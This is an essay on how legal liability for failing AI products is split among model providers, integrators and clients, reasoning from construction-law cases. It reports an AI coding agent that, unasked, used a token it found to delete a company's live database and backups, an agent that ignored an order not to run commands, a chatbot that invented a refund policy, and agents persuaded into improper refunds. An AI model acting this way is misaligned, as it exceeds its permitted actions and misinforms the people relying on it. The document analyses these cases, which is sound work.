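# Liability for failures in products built on foundation models: model providers, integrators and clients

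## The parties, their contracts and the kinds of failure

A foundation model is a large AI model that one company trains on broad data and other companies adapt to many different jobs. A business that wants an AI product often buys it from an integrator, a company that adds instructions, data, tools, further training or safeguards to someone else's model. If the product fails and somebody loses money, the loss falls on the company that trained the model, the integrator, the business that bought the product, or whoever was harmed. Contracts settle part of this, and general law settles the rest. Construction lawyers have long dealt with a similar problem, because a building also contains parts that one firm makes, another installs and a third uses. Many of their concepts can be applied to AI, although some fit it poorly.

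One such chain failed on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database. PocketOS, a small company, makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It was using Cursor, a programming tool in which an AI model acts as an agent, carrying out a task through a series of actions instead of only answering questions. The model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described the sequence in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing routine work in a test copy of the system when it encountered a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and sent a single command. The live database and its backups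 were gone nine seconds later.

The next morning, customers arrived to collect their cars and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). That left the disruption and the work of repairing it as the remaining loss. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it published the article.

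Anthropic was the model provider, Cursor the integrator and PocketOS the client, the organisation that uses the product. (The EU's AI Act calls the client the "deployer", while some academic writers use that word for the integrator.) The rental firms had a contract with PocketOS, and the people waiting for cars had one with a rental firm, but neither group had bought anything from Cursor or Anthropic. They were outsiders to those two companies, meaning people harmed by a product who have no contract with the party they might want to sue. Crane blamed Cursor, Railway and the backup arrangements, and put off the question of "model-level responsibility versus integration-level responsibility".

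### The contracts, and the missing one

The model provider contracts with the integrator, and that contract can leave the provider with a good deal of power after the sale. In November 2025 PIRG, an American consumer group, reported that a talking teddy bear called Kumma had told its testers how to find and light matches and had talked at length about sex. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) reported that OpenAI then suspended the bear's maker, the Singapore company FoloToy. OpenAI told Fox Business in *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities* that its rules "apply to every developer using our API" and that it monitors and enforces them. (An API is the connection through which an integrator's software sends requests to a model.) In August 2026 OpenAI used a change-of-control clause to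 end its supply to Cursor on 76 days' notice, according to the newsletter The State of AI, and Cursor's customers were not parties to that clause.

The integrator's contract with the client sets the price and describes the product. A subscriber to a tool like Cursor mostly accepts standard terms, but a client that commissions its own system can negotiate what the product must do, which tests it must pass and how long the integrator must keep fixing defects.

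The client also has contracts with its own customers, and a customer harmed by a bad answer will usually turn to the client first. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares, and it told him that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. No such policy existed. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts that a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument in February 2024 and ordered the airline to pay. Moffatt's claim did not depend on who had built the chatbot.

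The client and the model provider normally have no contract with each other. Generally, only the parties to a contract can sue on it, so a client that loses money because of the model cannot sue the provider for breach of contract. The client claims against the integrator, which may then try to recover from the provider under a separate contract. That contract contains different promises and may include a liability cap, a limit on how much one side can recover from the other. A client can contract directly with the provider by opening its own account and having the integrator work through it, but the client is then bound by the provider's terms.

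Outside observers see little of these arrangements. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to chart relationships among about 9,700 organisations, but warns that such documents omit private deals. It describes the result as more of a network than a chain. A company is "upstream" of another if it supplies something the other's AI work needs, and the same company can be upstream in one relationship and downstream in another.

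A party that fails to do what it promised in a contract breaches it and owes the other side compensation for the resulting loss. A warranty is a contractual promise about the quality or condition of what a party supplies. If an integrator warrants that its agent will pay only the refunds that company policy allows, one improper refund breaks the warranty, however careful the integrator was. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's loss from a stated kind of claim, such as what the client must pay customers whom the agent misinforms. Negligence does not require a contract. A person is negligent if they owe someone a duty of care, fall below the standard that the duty sets and so cause foreseeable harm. Strict liability does not depend on fault, and in this field it comes mainly from the law on defective products.

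In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, concluded that contracts will probably remain the main way of dividing AI losses within the supply chain. If there is no warranty and nobody is at fault, whoever first suffered the loss generally bears it. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), which summarises the statement, adds that English strict liability currently covers AI only inside a physical product, so it could cover a talking toy bear that injures a child but not a coding agent.

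### What each party can change and what it can see

The model provider controls the original training and the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. It knows the results of its own tests, can watch for forbidden uses, and can cut off an integrator. It does not know the client's refund policy or which of the client's files hold a dangerous token.

The integrator writes the instructions that the model receives before it starts work, connects tools to it, and sometimes fine-tunes it, which means training it further on examples from the client's trade. It can also replace the model. AFP reported, citing FoloToy's website, that Kumma had moved to a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Written instructions are the weakest of the integrator's controls. Crane complains that a rule in a prompt is only advice, and that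 firm limits belong in the tools, through tokens that permit one kind of operation and deletions that an agent cannot confirm by itself. He seems right, because even a model that has been persuaded or confused cannot pay out money through a tool that doesn't allow payments.

The client decides who uses the product, which data and permissions it gets and whether anyone checks its work. It also knows best what damage a mistake would do. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes how poorly knowledge of the risks is shared among the companies involved. Model providers know how their models tend to fail but not how anyone will use them. Integrators, which are often smaller and less technically capable, adapt the models to the settings where harm occurs. Clients understand the use but may never hear of weaknesses that a provider or integrator has already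 found. A company may keep a known risk confidential or fail to notice one it created. A risk may also arise from the combination of two companies' technologies, in which case there is nothing to report until the client starts using the product.

How far these powers separate depends on the deal. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, sets out seven arrangements that researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies had identified.

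| Arrangement | Control and skill |
|---|---|
| A company develops its own system with its own staff, software and data | The company has the most control possible and a clear responsibility for risks |
| A company buys systems and components from several others, combines them and supplies the result | It understands the parts in outline but may lack the expertise to monitor them |
| A company trains a system and a second company sends it queries through a limited API | The first company has a high level of control; the second may be unable to correct errors in the model |
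| A company custom-builds a system for a second company under contract | The second company has a high level of control but may lack the expertise to assess risks |
| A company sells a complete system and the buyer trains it further on its own data | The seller keeps some control; the buyer needs staff who can monitor the system |
| A company sells a complete system with direct access to the model, which the buyer retrains | The seller knows less about the resulting model and controls less of it |
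| A company sells code, and the buyer trains a model with it on its own data | Here too the seller has less knowledge and less control |

A client that commissions a custom system can thus have considerable control over it but lack the skill to exercise that control. Products also combine these arrangements. An integrator that uses a foundation model through an API to build a custom agent is the weaker party in its deal with the model provider and the expert in its deal with the client. The map dates from 2023 and has no row for a company like Railway, which supplied neither the model nor the product but whose interface carried out the deletion.

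Car manufacturing is the nearest industrial comparison. A car maker buys brakes, airbags and electronics from suppliers, assembles them and sells the car under its own name, and the driver has no contract with the firm that made the brakes. Reed and colleagues cite earlier work by Hacker, Engel and Mauer that likened AI supply chains to manufacturing chains of this sort. The comparison describes the contracts well, but the suppliers differ in what they can foresee and in their bargaining power. A brake supplier knows what its brakes are for. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that the developer of a general-purpose model does not build for any one task and cannot foresee many of the uses. A large car maker can often dictate terms to its suppliers, whereas a small number of model providers supply everybody and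 have, in Wang and colleagues' view, immense market power.

Under the American component-parts doctrine, the supplier of a part is liable for harm only if the part itself is defective, if the integration makes it defective, or if the supplier participated substantially in the integration. The doctrine assumes that the part remains distinct inside the product, as a car's brake does when a mechanic can remove it and test it on a bench. Wang and colleagues argue that once an integrator has fine-tuned a model, adapted it or built it into a larger application, nobody can cleanly separate the original model from the additions. This is persuasive for fine-tuning but looks too strong for the other cases, because an integrator that only writes instructions and connects tools does not change the weights, and an engineer can run the same model without the additions and compare the results.

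### Four kinds of failure

A fault in a model tends to appear across the products that use it. Crane cites a December 2025 incident in which a Cursor user told the agent not to run anything. The agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. If the model disregards plain instructions in one tool, it will probably do so in others.

The same incident involved a fault in the integration. Cursor marketed its Plan Mode as restricting agents to read-only operations until the user approves, and a member of Cursor's team publicly acknowledged a critical bug in how that limit was enforced. If the limit had worked, the model's failure to follow instructions would probably have done no damage.

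A client misuses a product by using it in a way that its makers excluded or that a sensible buyer would avoid. A clear example would be an energy company that bought an agent to answer questions about bills and then let it disconnect households. Real cases are less clear. The token that the agent found at PocketOS gave full access to the company's Railway account, and PocketOS had left it where the agent could read it. Crane responds that Railway gave no warning of what the token could do and offered no narrower kind. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says narrower tokens existed but concedes that the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious.

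Some failures arise only when components that work well separately are combined. Railway's interface carried out a command as soon as it had checked a token, and automated scripts had long relied on this. A script does only what its author wrote, but people buy agents to choose their own means to a goal, so an interface without any pause becomes dangerous once an agent can reach it. Wang and colleagues argue that testing a model alone cannot adequately reveal such harms, because they arise from the model and its application together. The PocketOS case is only a partial example, because Railway has since put a 48-hour delay on such deletions, which suggests that the interface had needed one.

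Outsiders seldom have the evidence needed to tell these failures apart. PIRG tested seven AI toys for its 2026 report, and the safety filters in two of them became less reliable as conversations went on, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). A tester cannot tell from a toy's answers alone whether the model or the toymaker's own filter failed.

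### Alignment failures and ordinary bugs

An alignment failure is behaviour that a model's makers or users did not intend and that comes from what the model has learned to pursue or prefer. For example, a model may flatter its users or misreport its own actions. An ordinary bug is a mistake in code, and a programmer can usually find the faulty line, correct it and rerun the same input to confirm the fix. An alignment failure can't be traced to a faulty line because the tendency lies somewhere in the model's weights. It may appear in one conversation and not in the next, while the software around the model works as designed. Abdelwahab makes a related point about the PocketOS deletion, which is that an agent works from an interpretation of its task, and the interpretation can drift. This agent treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem.

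It can then be hard to state which requirement the product broke. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it quoted a rule against running destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user requests them. The command that wiped the volume was not a git command, so the rule, read literally, did not cover it. A competent employee would have understood that a rule against lesser damage also forbids greater damage, and the agent wrote much the same afterwards. One can blame the model for missing the point of the rule, or whoever drafted the rule so narrowly.

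The agent's answer is poor evidence of why the agent acted, so Crane gives it too much weight by calling it a confession. Reed and colleagues note that a language model asked for its reasoning will produce a plausible explanation that has no necessary connection with the truth. The answer is some evidence of which rules the agent had received, and Crane says that those rules match Cursor's published wording and PocketOS's own.

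An integrator can limit a model's bad tendency with stricter tools, or try to train it away if the integrator has the access, but only the model provider can correct it in the model that everyone else uses. When a failure occurs once in many thousands of conversations, a few clean runs after a repair are very little evidence that the repair worked.

### The electricity supplier

For example, an electricity supplier might hire an integrator to build a customer-service agent on a foundation model that the supplier names. The agent can issue refunds and handles 1,000,000 conversations a year. In one conversation out of 20,000, an insistent customer persuades it to grant a refund that is not due. Each of these refunds costs the supplier £2,000, so the 50 failures a year cost it £100,000.

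The supplier, which is the client here, has a contract with the integrator, and the integrator has one with the model provider. The supplier and the model provider have no contract with each other. The model provider trained the model, the integrator wrote the instructions and connected the refund tool, and the supplier chose the model and set the refund policy. Unlike Moffatt, who lost money and complained, the customers who receive these refunds gain from them and have no reason to report anything.

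## Specified components: when the client chose the model

The electricity supplier in the refund example told its integrator which foundation model to use. Construction lawyers call a part that the client picks by name a specified component. If the part is bad, the contractor can say that it only used what the client asked for, and the client can answer that it paid for a product that works. Judges have settled this dispute in cases about roof tiles, concrete columns and a helicopter bolt. None of these cases involved an AI model, so they apply to models only by analogy.

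### The tiles that crumbled

McManus Childs was building a housing estate and told its roofing contractor, Young & Marten, to use "Somerset 13" tiles, which only one firm made. The tiles looked sound, but a year after the roofers finished, many began to crumble because of a hidden defect. The house buyers sued the developer, which claimed from the roofers. The House of Lords decided the case in 1968. *Fitness for purpose in construction*, a Designing Buildings guide for the building trade, describes how the judges separated two promises that the law normally implies in a contract for work and materials. One is that the materials will be of good quality, and the other is that they will suit the job.

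The roofers had not promised that Somerset 13 tiles would suit the job. According to *Fitness for purpose terms implied by common law*, a chapter in a guide to construction law, the developer had not relied on the roofers' skill in choosing the tile, so it was responsible for choosing a suitable one. But although the developer had decided that properly made Somerset 13 tiles would do, it had no way of knowing whether the tiles delivered were properly made. The roofers were therefore liable for the tiles' quality, even though no amount of care would have shown them the defect.

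The Law Commission's *Law of Contract Implied terms in Contracts for the Supply of Goods* (1977) gives some of the judges' reasons for a result that looks hard on the roofers. A contractor can normally recover from whoever sold it the goods, whereas the client has no contract with that seller and would probably be left with nothing. Contractors also tend to charge more for materials than they pay for them, so treating them like any other seller does them no serious injustice. An earlier court had made a garage pay when one of six connecting rods it fitted to a car failed, even though another firm had made the rod and nobody could have expected the garage to find the fault.

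Among the judges in the tile case, Lord Wilberforce went furthest on recovery. In a passage reproduced by the legal research company Alexi, he said that a dealer can get a similar warranty from its own supplier, so that responsibility ends up "with the manufacturer, or whoever else has brought the defect about". On this view, the contractor usually passes liability up the chain and bears the loss only if it cannot recover from its supplier.

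Jones (1985), in *Subcontractors*, warned that one different term in the lower contract is enough to break the chain. Suppose the integrator promises the electricity supplier that the agent will follow the refund policy, while the model provider promises the integrator only that the service will be available. If the agent then gives a refund that breaks the policy, the integrator has breached its contract with the supplier, but the provider has not breached its contract with the integrator.

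### The columns and the supplier's terms

In Gloucestershire County Council v Richardson, decided immediately after the tile case, the House of Lords held that the builder was not liable. The council's architect had instructed the builder, who was extending a technical college, to accept a particular firm's quotation for concrete columns. The columns had hidden manufacturing faults and cracked after they were put up. As Designing Buildings explains, the firm's conditions of sale restricted its liability for bad columns. The building contract gave the builder no right to object to the firm, even if the firm would not cover the builder's own liability to the council. The contract did give the builder these rights for subcontractors nominated by the council, so their omission for suppliers looked deliberate.

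The Law Commission records that the judges divided over whether to imply a promise of fitness. Lord Pearson would have implied one and Lord Upjohn would not, while Lords Pearce and Wilberforce thought that this contract had excluded a promise that might otherwise have existed. The decision is therefore better authority on that form of contract than on suppliers imposed by clients in general.

Lord Reid had left room for a similar result in the tile case. He thought it would be unreasonable to hold the contractor liable for hidden defects in a part if its sole maker would sell only on terms that excluded or limited the maker's ordinary liability, and both client and contractor knew this when they signed. Many foundation models come close to that description, since a proprietary model has one maker, whose standard terms usually limit its liability and are available to both sides. But the exception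 depends on what both sides knew, so an integrator that hopes to rely on it should show the client those terms before signing.

### The roof that leaked by design

In *Norta Wallpapers v John Sisk Ltd* (1977), a factory owner required its contractor to take the roof from a specialist firm that designed, made and erected such roofs. More than a year later the roof began to leak. An arbitrator attributed 85 per cent of the problem to the design of the roof lights, whose sills should have been at least six inches above the roof surface. The contractor did not dispute that it was liable for the specialist's poor materials and workmanship, but the Supreme Court of Ireland held that it was not liable for the design. The owner had accepted the specialist's tender before it engaged the contractor, and the contractor had no chance to apply its own judgement to the roof.

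The specialist had agreed to indemnify the contractor against any liability caused by the specialist's breach of the subcontract. Henchy J, who gave the main judgment, described recovery from the subcontractor as the basis for making contractors liable in such cases, but he still held that this contractor was not liable. Being able to recover a loss from a subcontractor is evidently not enough to make a contractor liable for a design that the client chose.

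Henchy J also suspected that the roof was defective in itself, not just unsuitable for this factory, because people buy roofs to keep the rain out. The leak would then be a defect of quality, like the one the roofers in the tile case had to pay for. He thought this made no difference, because it would be unreasonable to imply a promise of either quality or fitness when the contractor had no say in the design.

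This matters for models because every copy of a model version has the same weights, whereas one batch of tiles can be bad even if the design is good. If the model gives in to insistent customers, every copy has that tendency, so the problem is more like a design fault than a bad batch. The closest equivalent to a bad batch is a mistake in running the model, such as the provider sending requests to the wrong version. If a court followed the Irish decision, a client that named the model would bear responsibility for most alignment failures as between itself and the integrator.

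A court that followed the tile case would ask whether the model met the minimum standard for models of its description. A current model that disregarded plain instructions in one conversation out of ten would surely fail, but one that a customer can persuade to ignore them once in 20,000 conversations may be as good as any on the market. In that case the electricity supplier chose both the model, which was sound, and the job, in which rare mistakes are expensive. The integrator would probably not be liable for the model on either approach, although it might still be liable for how it connected the refund tool.

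### Warranting one's own plans

American courts put more of the risk on the client. George Spearin contracted to build a dry dock at the Brooklyn Navy Yard, and he moved a sewer that crossed the site, as the government's plans required. About a year later, during heavy rain and a high tide, a dam in a connecting sewer forced water back, which burst the new section and flooded the excavation. The plans did not show the dam and the officials had not known about it, but they knew the sewers had overflowed before, and nobody had told Spearin. In United States v. Spearin (1918), the Supreme Court held that an owner who supplies plans impliedly warrants that they are adequate. The usual clauses requiring a builder to visit the site and check the plans did not shift that risk to Spearin.

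The American rule gives a contractor a defence and also lets it claim the extra cost of making a bad plan work. In England, the House of Lords refused in Thorn v London Corporation (1876) to imply a promise by the client that its plans for a bridge could be carried out. If the electricity supplier's chosen model were so easily persuaded that the integrator had to add a second model to check every refund, an American integrator could try to charge the supplier for the second model, but an English one would generally need a contract term allowing it to.

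The American warranty covers design specifications, which tell the contractor what to use and how to put it together, such as "Use this version of this model with these instructions." It does not cover performance specifications, which state a result and leave the method to the contractor, such as "Pay no refund outside the policy." Many contracts contain both kinds, so the court has to ask how much freedom the contractor had over whatever failed. If the client chose the model and left the safeguards to the integrator, the client warrants only the model. The warranty also covers only losses that result solely from the client's specification, so an integrator that left out an ordinary limit on refunds would struggle to rely on it.

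English judges draw a similar line by looking at what the client left open. *Fitness for purpose terms implied by common law* gives two examples. A builder who followed a specification for a house with unrendered nine-inch walls was not liable when rain came through one of them, because he could not have kept the rain out without departing from the specification. But a firm that made a ship's propeller to a customer's specification was liable when it proved too noisy, because the customer had left one thing, the thickness of the blades, to the firm's judgement. An express promise of results can displace the client's responsibility altogether. In *Steel Company of Canada Ltd v Willand Management Ltd* (1966), the court held a contractor to its guarantee of weathertight roofs even though the owner had prescribed the material.

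Combining the parts is also design work, even if every part is standard. Designing Buildings describes a dispute over a fire-protection system in which the company that supplied the electronic controls argued that it had only matched pieces of standard equipment. The judge found that the company had done design work and that the other side had consulted it as an expert. An integrator that connects a model to a refund tool is in much the same position. The electricity supplier chose the model, but that does not excuse an integrator that let the agent pay out £2,000 without a check.

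### A promise straight from the maker

If the contractor is not liable, the client may want to sue the maker, with whom it has no contract. Negligence is a weak option when the loss is only financial. In *Simaan General Contracting Company v Pilkington Glass Ltd (No. 2)* (vLex), a main contractor sued a glass maker directly because the panels for a building were not the right shade of green. The trial judge found that the maker owed the contractor a duty of care, but the Court of Appeal reversed this in 1988.

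Shanklin Pier Ltd v Detel Products (1951) offers a better route. The owner of a pier on the Isle of Wight had hired contractors to repaint it. Detel, a paint maker, assured the owner that its paint would last seven to ten years, and the owner told the contractors to buy it. The paint lasted about three months. The owner had no contract of sale with Detel because the contractors had bought the paint. But the judge found a second contract alongside the sale, between Detel and the owner, in which Detel promised the paint would last and the owner, in return, had its contractors buy it.

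The same could happen with a model. If the provider's sales staff tell the electricity supplier that the model will keep to a refund policy under pressure from customers, and the supplier names the model because of this, the supplier may have a direct claim against the provider, as long as the words amount to a promise. A benchmark score on a public web page is weak evidence of a promise about refunds, because it is only a test result. A written answer to the supplier's own question about refunds is much stronger. The claim could also fail if the supplier has accepted terms from the provider that exclude earlier assurances, and a client with its own account has probably accepted terms of some kind. A client with enough bargaining power can avoid these doubts by getting a signed warranty from the provider before it names the model.

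### The argument in steps

An integrator that wants to avoid liability for a named model can argue from three premises:

1. The client relied on its own judgement in choosing the model.
2. The integrator could not refuse the model or inspect it.
3. The integrator cannot recover from the provider.

If the client relied on its own judgement, the promise of suitability does not apply, but the promise of quality still can, as it did for the tiles. The integrator can avoid that promise too only if at least one of the other premises holds.

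In *Christopher Hill Ltd v Ashington Piggeries Ltd* (1972), the House of Lords accepted that a buyer may rely on his own judgement for some purposes and on the seller's for others. The buyer had given a feed company his own recipe for mink food, and the food harmed his mink. A client can similarly rely on its own judgement for the choice of model and on the integrator's for the instructions and tools.

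A contractor may be free to refuse a part but unable to inspect it. The roofers were liable even though they could not see inside the tiles. In 1974, however, the High Court of Australia ruled for a service company that had fitted a bolt with a hidden machining defect to a helicopter's tail rotor. The bolt failed over Sydney, and the crash killed everyone on board. *Helicopter Sales (Australia) Pty. Ltd. v. Rotor Work Pty. Ltd. and Another*, a 1975 case note in the Melbourne University Law Review, recounts that the owner was the service company's parent and knew that the company had no equipment for testing parts. Aviation rules required each part to come with a supplier's note certifying that it had been inspected and tested. The majority held that, in these circumstances, the service company had made no promise of quality. Jacobs J dissented, reasoning that a promise of quality covers defects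 nobody could have found, so it did not matter that the company could not look for them.

The case note agrees with Jacobs J, and he seems right, at least on the question of inspection. An integrator cannot identify a model's tendencies by examining its weights, but it can test how the model behaves, whereas the service company had no comparable way to test the bolt. The majority's point about the certificate is stronger, because the parties had arguably agreed on what would count as proof of quality. The integrator could make the same argument if the electricity supplier agreed to accept the provider's published safety tests in place of any testing by the integrator.

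Whether an integrator can refuse the client's model depends on when the client names it. A contractor can turn down a job before signing, as the roofers could have, but the builder in the Gloucestershire case had already signed a contract that set aside a sum for columns from a supplier the council would name later. An integrator that learns the model's name before it signs can raise its price, limit its promises or walk away. If the client names or changes the model afterwards, the integrator can object only if the contract gives it that right. Without that right, it has a much better case for escaping liability.

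The premises hold to different degrees in four common arrangements.

| What the client does | Did it rely on its own judgement? | Could the integrator refuse or inspect the model? | If the provider will not pay, who accepted that risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a model family | Yes for the family, not for the version | It can reject a version but not the family, and can test versions against each other | Mostly the client, which imposed the provider |
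| Names an exact version | Yes | It can only test that version and object | The client, if it knew the provider's terms |
| Picks from the integrator's shortlist | Only in choosing among models that the integrator had put forward | It could have left any model off the list | The integrator, which listed the provider |
| Leaves the choice open | No | It had a free choice | The integrator |

The hardest disputes arise when the client names a model family but leaves the version open. The propeller case suggests that the integrator is responsible for the version it picks, because that choice was left to its skill. But leaving a choice open does not always show reliance. Estates Gazette reports a case in which a council sued over unsuitable fill around a building's foundations. The crucial question was whether the council had left the type of slag to the contractors' discretion and skill. The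 council won at first but lost on appeal. An integrator is in a weaker position than those contractors, since its clients pay it largely for knowing how the versions of a model differ. If the small, cheap version of a family gives in to customers more often than the large one, the integrator should be responsible for picking it, but the client bears the risk of a weakness common to the whole family.

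A client that names an exact version most closely resembles the developer with its Somerset 13 tiles, and it takes the risk that the version does not suit the job. The integrator must still deliver that version. In Maitland Chambers' *Trac Time Control Ltd v Moss Plastic Parts Ltd* (2004), a supplier of plastic housings for lights breached its contract by using material that did not match the specification. The lighting manufacturer that received them had not been negligent in missing defects that were not obvious. An integrator whose provider substituted another version without notice might likewise have taken proper care, but it would still have failed to deliver the version it promised its client.

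None of these cases involves a client choosing from an integrator's shortlist. A client that chooses the cheapest of three models probably assumes that the integrator would not have listed one that was unfit for the job, so the integrator should be liable for suitability as well as quality. That would change if the integrator had explained that the cheapest model gave in to customers more often and the client chose it anyway.

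If the client leaves the choice of model to the integrator, the integrator has almost no argument against liability for a defect in it. In *Hancock v B. W. Brazier (Anerley) Ltd* (reproduced on vLex), a builder laid floors on hardcore that contained sodium sulphate, which broke up the floors. Nobody could have seen the chemical in the hardcore, and the judge said that the builder was in no way at fault, but the builder still had to pay.

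### Whether a hosted model is a component at all

All these strict promises concern materials. For the work itself, a contractor normally promises only reasonable care. A tile passes from maker to roofer to house, but an integrator that uses a hosted model never receives the model, because the weights stay on the provider's computers. Even a customer who hires goods has possession of them for a while. One can therefore argue that the model is a service the integrator buys in, and that an integrator that took reasonable care is not liable when the service goes wrong.

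English judges have avoided a similar difficulty with software. In St Albans City and District Council v International Computers Ltd (1996), Sir Iain Glidewell said that a computer program is not in itself goods, but that a contract to supply one still carries an implied promise of reasonable fitness. His remark was not needed for the decision, so it does not bind later courts. It is consistent with the older cases, in which judges extended the promises implied in sales contracts to repair work because that seemed reasonable.

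The reasons in the tile case do not depend on possession either, because the chain of contracts is the same for a hosted model as for a tile. If possession were decisive, an integrator that ran an open-weight model on its own machines could be strictly liable for defects in it, while one that used the same model through an API would owe only reasonable care. The model would fail in the same way in both products, so it is hard to see why the client's rights should differ. It is more sensible to treat the hosted model as a component, though an English court might feel bound by the older distinction between goods and services. The parties can avoid the question by stating in the contract that the model is part of what the integrator supplies.

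The argument is much weaker if the client has its own account with the provider and the integrator works through it. The integrator then supplies only its own work, and the client's complaint about the model falls under its contract with the provider.

### Warning the client about its choice

An integrator that is not liable for the model still has to take reasonable care in its own work, which can include warning the client that the model is a poor choice. In Plant Construction v Clive Adams Associates (2000), the client's engineer had told a subcontractor how to prop up a factory roof during building work, and the roof collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that the subcontractor had a duty to warn because it knew the props were dangerously inadequate. The court left open whether a contractor has the same duty if it ought to have known of a danger but did not, or if it knew of a defect that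 was not dangerous.

Improper refunds don't endanger anyone, so the court left cases like the electricity supplier's open. There is still a good argument for a duty. Clients hire integrators largely for their knowledge of models, and a competent integrator that had seen customers talk this model into refunds on another project would surely mention it. An integrator that had never seen the problem is harder to blame, since such a rare failure is easy to miss.

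The warning has to be specific enough to act on. A general contract term that AI can make mistakes would not help the supplier decide anything. If the integrator says that the model grants an improper refund in roughly one conversation out of 20,000, the supplier can work out that this will cost about £100,000 a year and compare that with the price of a safeguard or another model. If the supplier then insists on its original choice, it has little ground to complain about those refunds.

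If the integrator knew and did not warn the supplier, the supplier still has to show what it would have done if warned. If it would have switched to a model that failed half as often, the integrator's silence cost it £50,000 a year, less the better model's extra cost, because it would have lost the other £50,000 anyway. If it would have ignored the warning, it recovers nothing.

Clients also have information that integrators need. The officials at the Brooklyn Navy Yard knew that the sewers overflowed, and an electricity supplier may know from its call centre that some customers will argue for an hour to get a refund. If the supplier doesn't tell the integrator, the integrator may test the agent only on polite customers.

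## Fitness for purpose and reasonable care

Whichever company chose the model, the electricity supplier's claim against its integrator also depends on what the integrator promised about the finished agent. If the integrator promised fitness for purpose, it is in breach if the agent fails to do its stated job, however careful the integrator was. If it promised only reasonable care, it is in breach only if its work fell below the standard of a competent firm in its trade. A firm can break the first promise without breaking the second, as happened at a wind farm in the Solway Firth, between England and Scotland.

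### The foundations that slipped

The UK Supreme Court decided the dispute in *MT Højgaard A/S v E.ON Climate & Renewables UK Robin Rigg East* (2017), and the Court of Appeal's *MT Højgaard A/S v E.ON Climate and Renewables* (2015) describes the engineering in more detail. In 2006 E.ON hired the contractor MT Højgaard to design and install the foundations for 60 turbines. Each foundation was a steel pile in the sea bed with a 120-tonne steel cylinder fitted over its top, and the turbine tower stood on the cylinder. Grout filled the gap between the pile and the cylinder, and friction was supposed to stop the cylinder from sliding down. Some designers added small ridges of weld, called shear keys, for more grip, although these could weaken the grout.

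E.ON required Højgaard to follow J101, an international standard published by the Norwegian certification agency Det Norske Veritas (DNV). J101 contained a formula for the strength of the grip. The formula indicated that the grip would be well above the required strength without shear keys, so Højgaard left them out, and DNV approved the design. But one value in the formula was wrong by a factor of about ten. DNV found the mistake in 2009, after foundations at another wind farm had begun to fail and a few months after Højgaard had finished work. In April 2010 the cylinders at Robin Rigg began to slip too. The two companies agreed that repairs would cost €26.25 million and asked the courts who should pay.

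The main conditions of Højgaard's contract required professional skill, good industry practice and work fit for its purpose, which the contract defined by reference to E.ON's requirements. One paragraph of a technical schedule added that the foundation design "shall ensure a lifetime of 20 years in every aspect without planned replacement".

The trial judge, Edwards-Stuart J, held in 2014 that the design was not negligent, because it was reasonable to use the value printed in J101. He still found Højgaard liable because, in his view, the paragraph in the schedule required it to achieve a result, in addition to its duty to follow the standard.

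The Court of Appeal disagreed. Jackson LJ noted that the other technical requirements referred to a "design life", and that a structure designed for 20 years will probably last that long but may not. The schedule also ranked only fourth among the contract documents. When the judges asked what Højgaard should have done beyond following J101, E.ON's barrister replied that it had to "go the extra mile". Jackson LJ thought the paragraph "too slender a thread" on which to hang a guarantee. Because a contractor would have to allow for a guarantee in its price, he thought E.ON should have flagged it clearly.

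In 2017 the Supreme Court restored the trial judge's decision. Lord Neuberger relied partly on the schedule's statement that its requirements were minimums and that the contractor had to identify where the design needed to be more rigorous. Højgaard could have assumed a weaker grip than J101 did without breaching its duty to follow J101, so the two duties did not conflict. Lord Neuberger would have reached the same conclusion without that statement. He said courts generally hold a contractor to the result it promised even if the client specified or approved the design.

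The decision is hard on Højgaard, which had no good reason to doubt the formula. In hindsight, Jackson LJ's question had an answer, since the experts agreed that shear keys would have prevented the slipping. But a strict promise applies even without such an answer, because it determines who pays if the foundations fail, whether or not anybody could have known better.

E.ON had less success with its complaints about how Højgaard had done the work. The contract required a contractor that left out shear keys to provide test data, and Højgaard had run no such tests. The Court of Appeal found a breach but awarded only £10, because the trial judge had concluded that tests would probably not have revealed the weakness. An electricity supplier that proves its integrator skipped a promised test could likewise recover very little if the test would probably not have revealed the fault.

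### When the law supplies the promise

If the contract does not address fitness for purpose, English law sometimes implies a promise of it. For goods and materials, as in the tile case, the implied promise depends on whether the client relied on the supplier's skill. According to CMS, a law firm, once the buyer has made its purpose known, the seller can avoid liability only by proving that the buyer did not rely on the seller's skill or did so unreasonably. In an example from Fenwick Elliott's *Implied terms*, a dealer supplied valves made for copper piping to a buyer whose pipes were plastic, so the valves were not reasonably fit for their purpose. For services, including design, statute implies only a promise of reasonable care and skill.

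American law draws much the same line. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a seller of goods impliedly promises fitness if it has reason to know the buyer's particular purpose and that the buyer is relying on the seller's skill to choose something suitable. A seller can usually exclude this promise in writing. The code's sales rules do not cover services, for which courts generally require only reasonable care. If a contract mixes goods and services, most courts ask which predominates.

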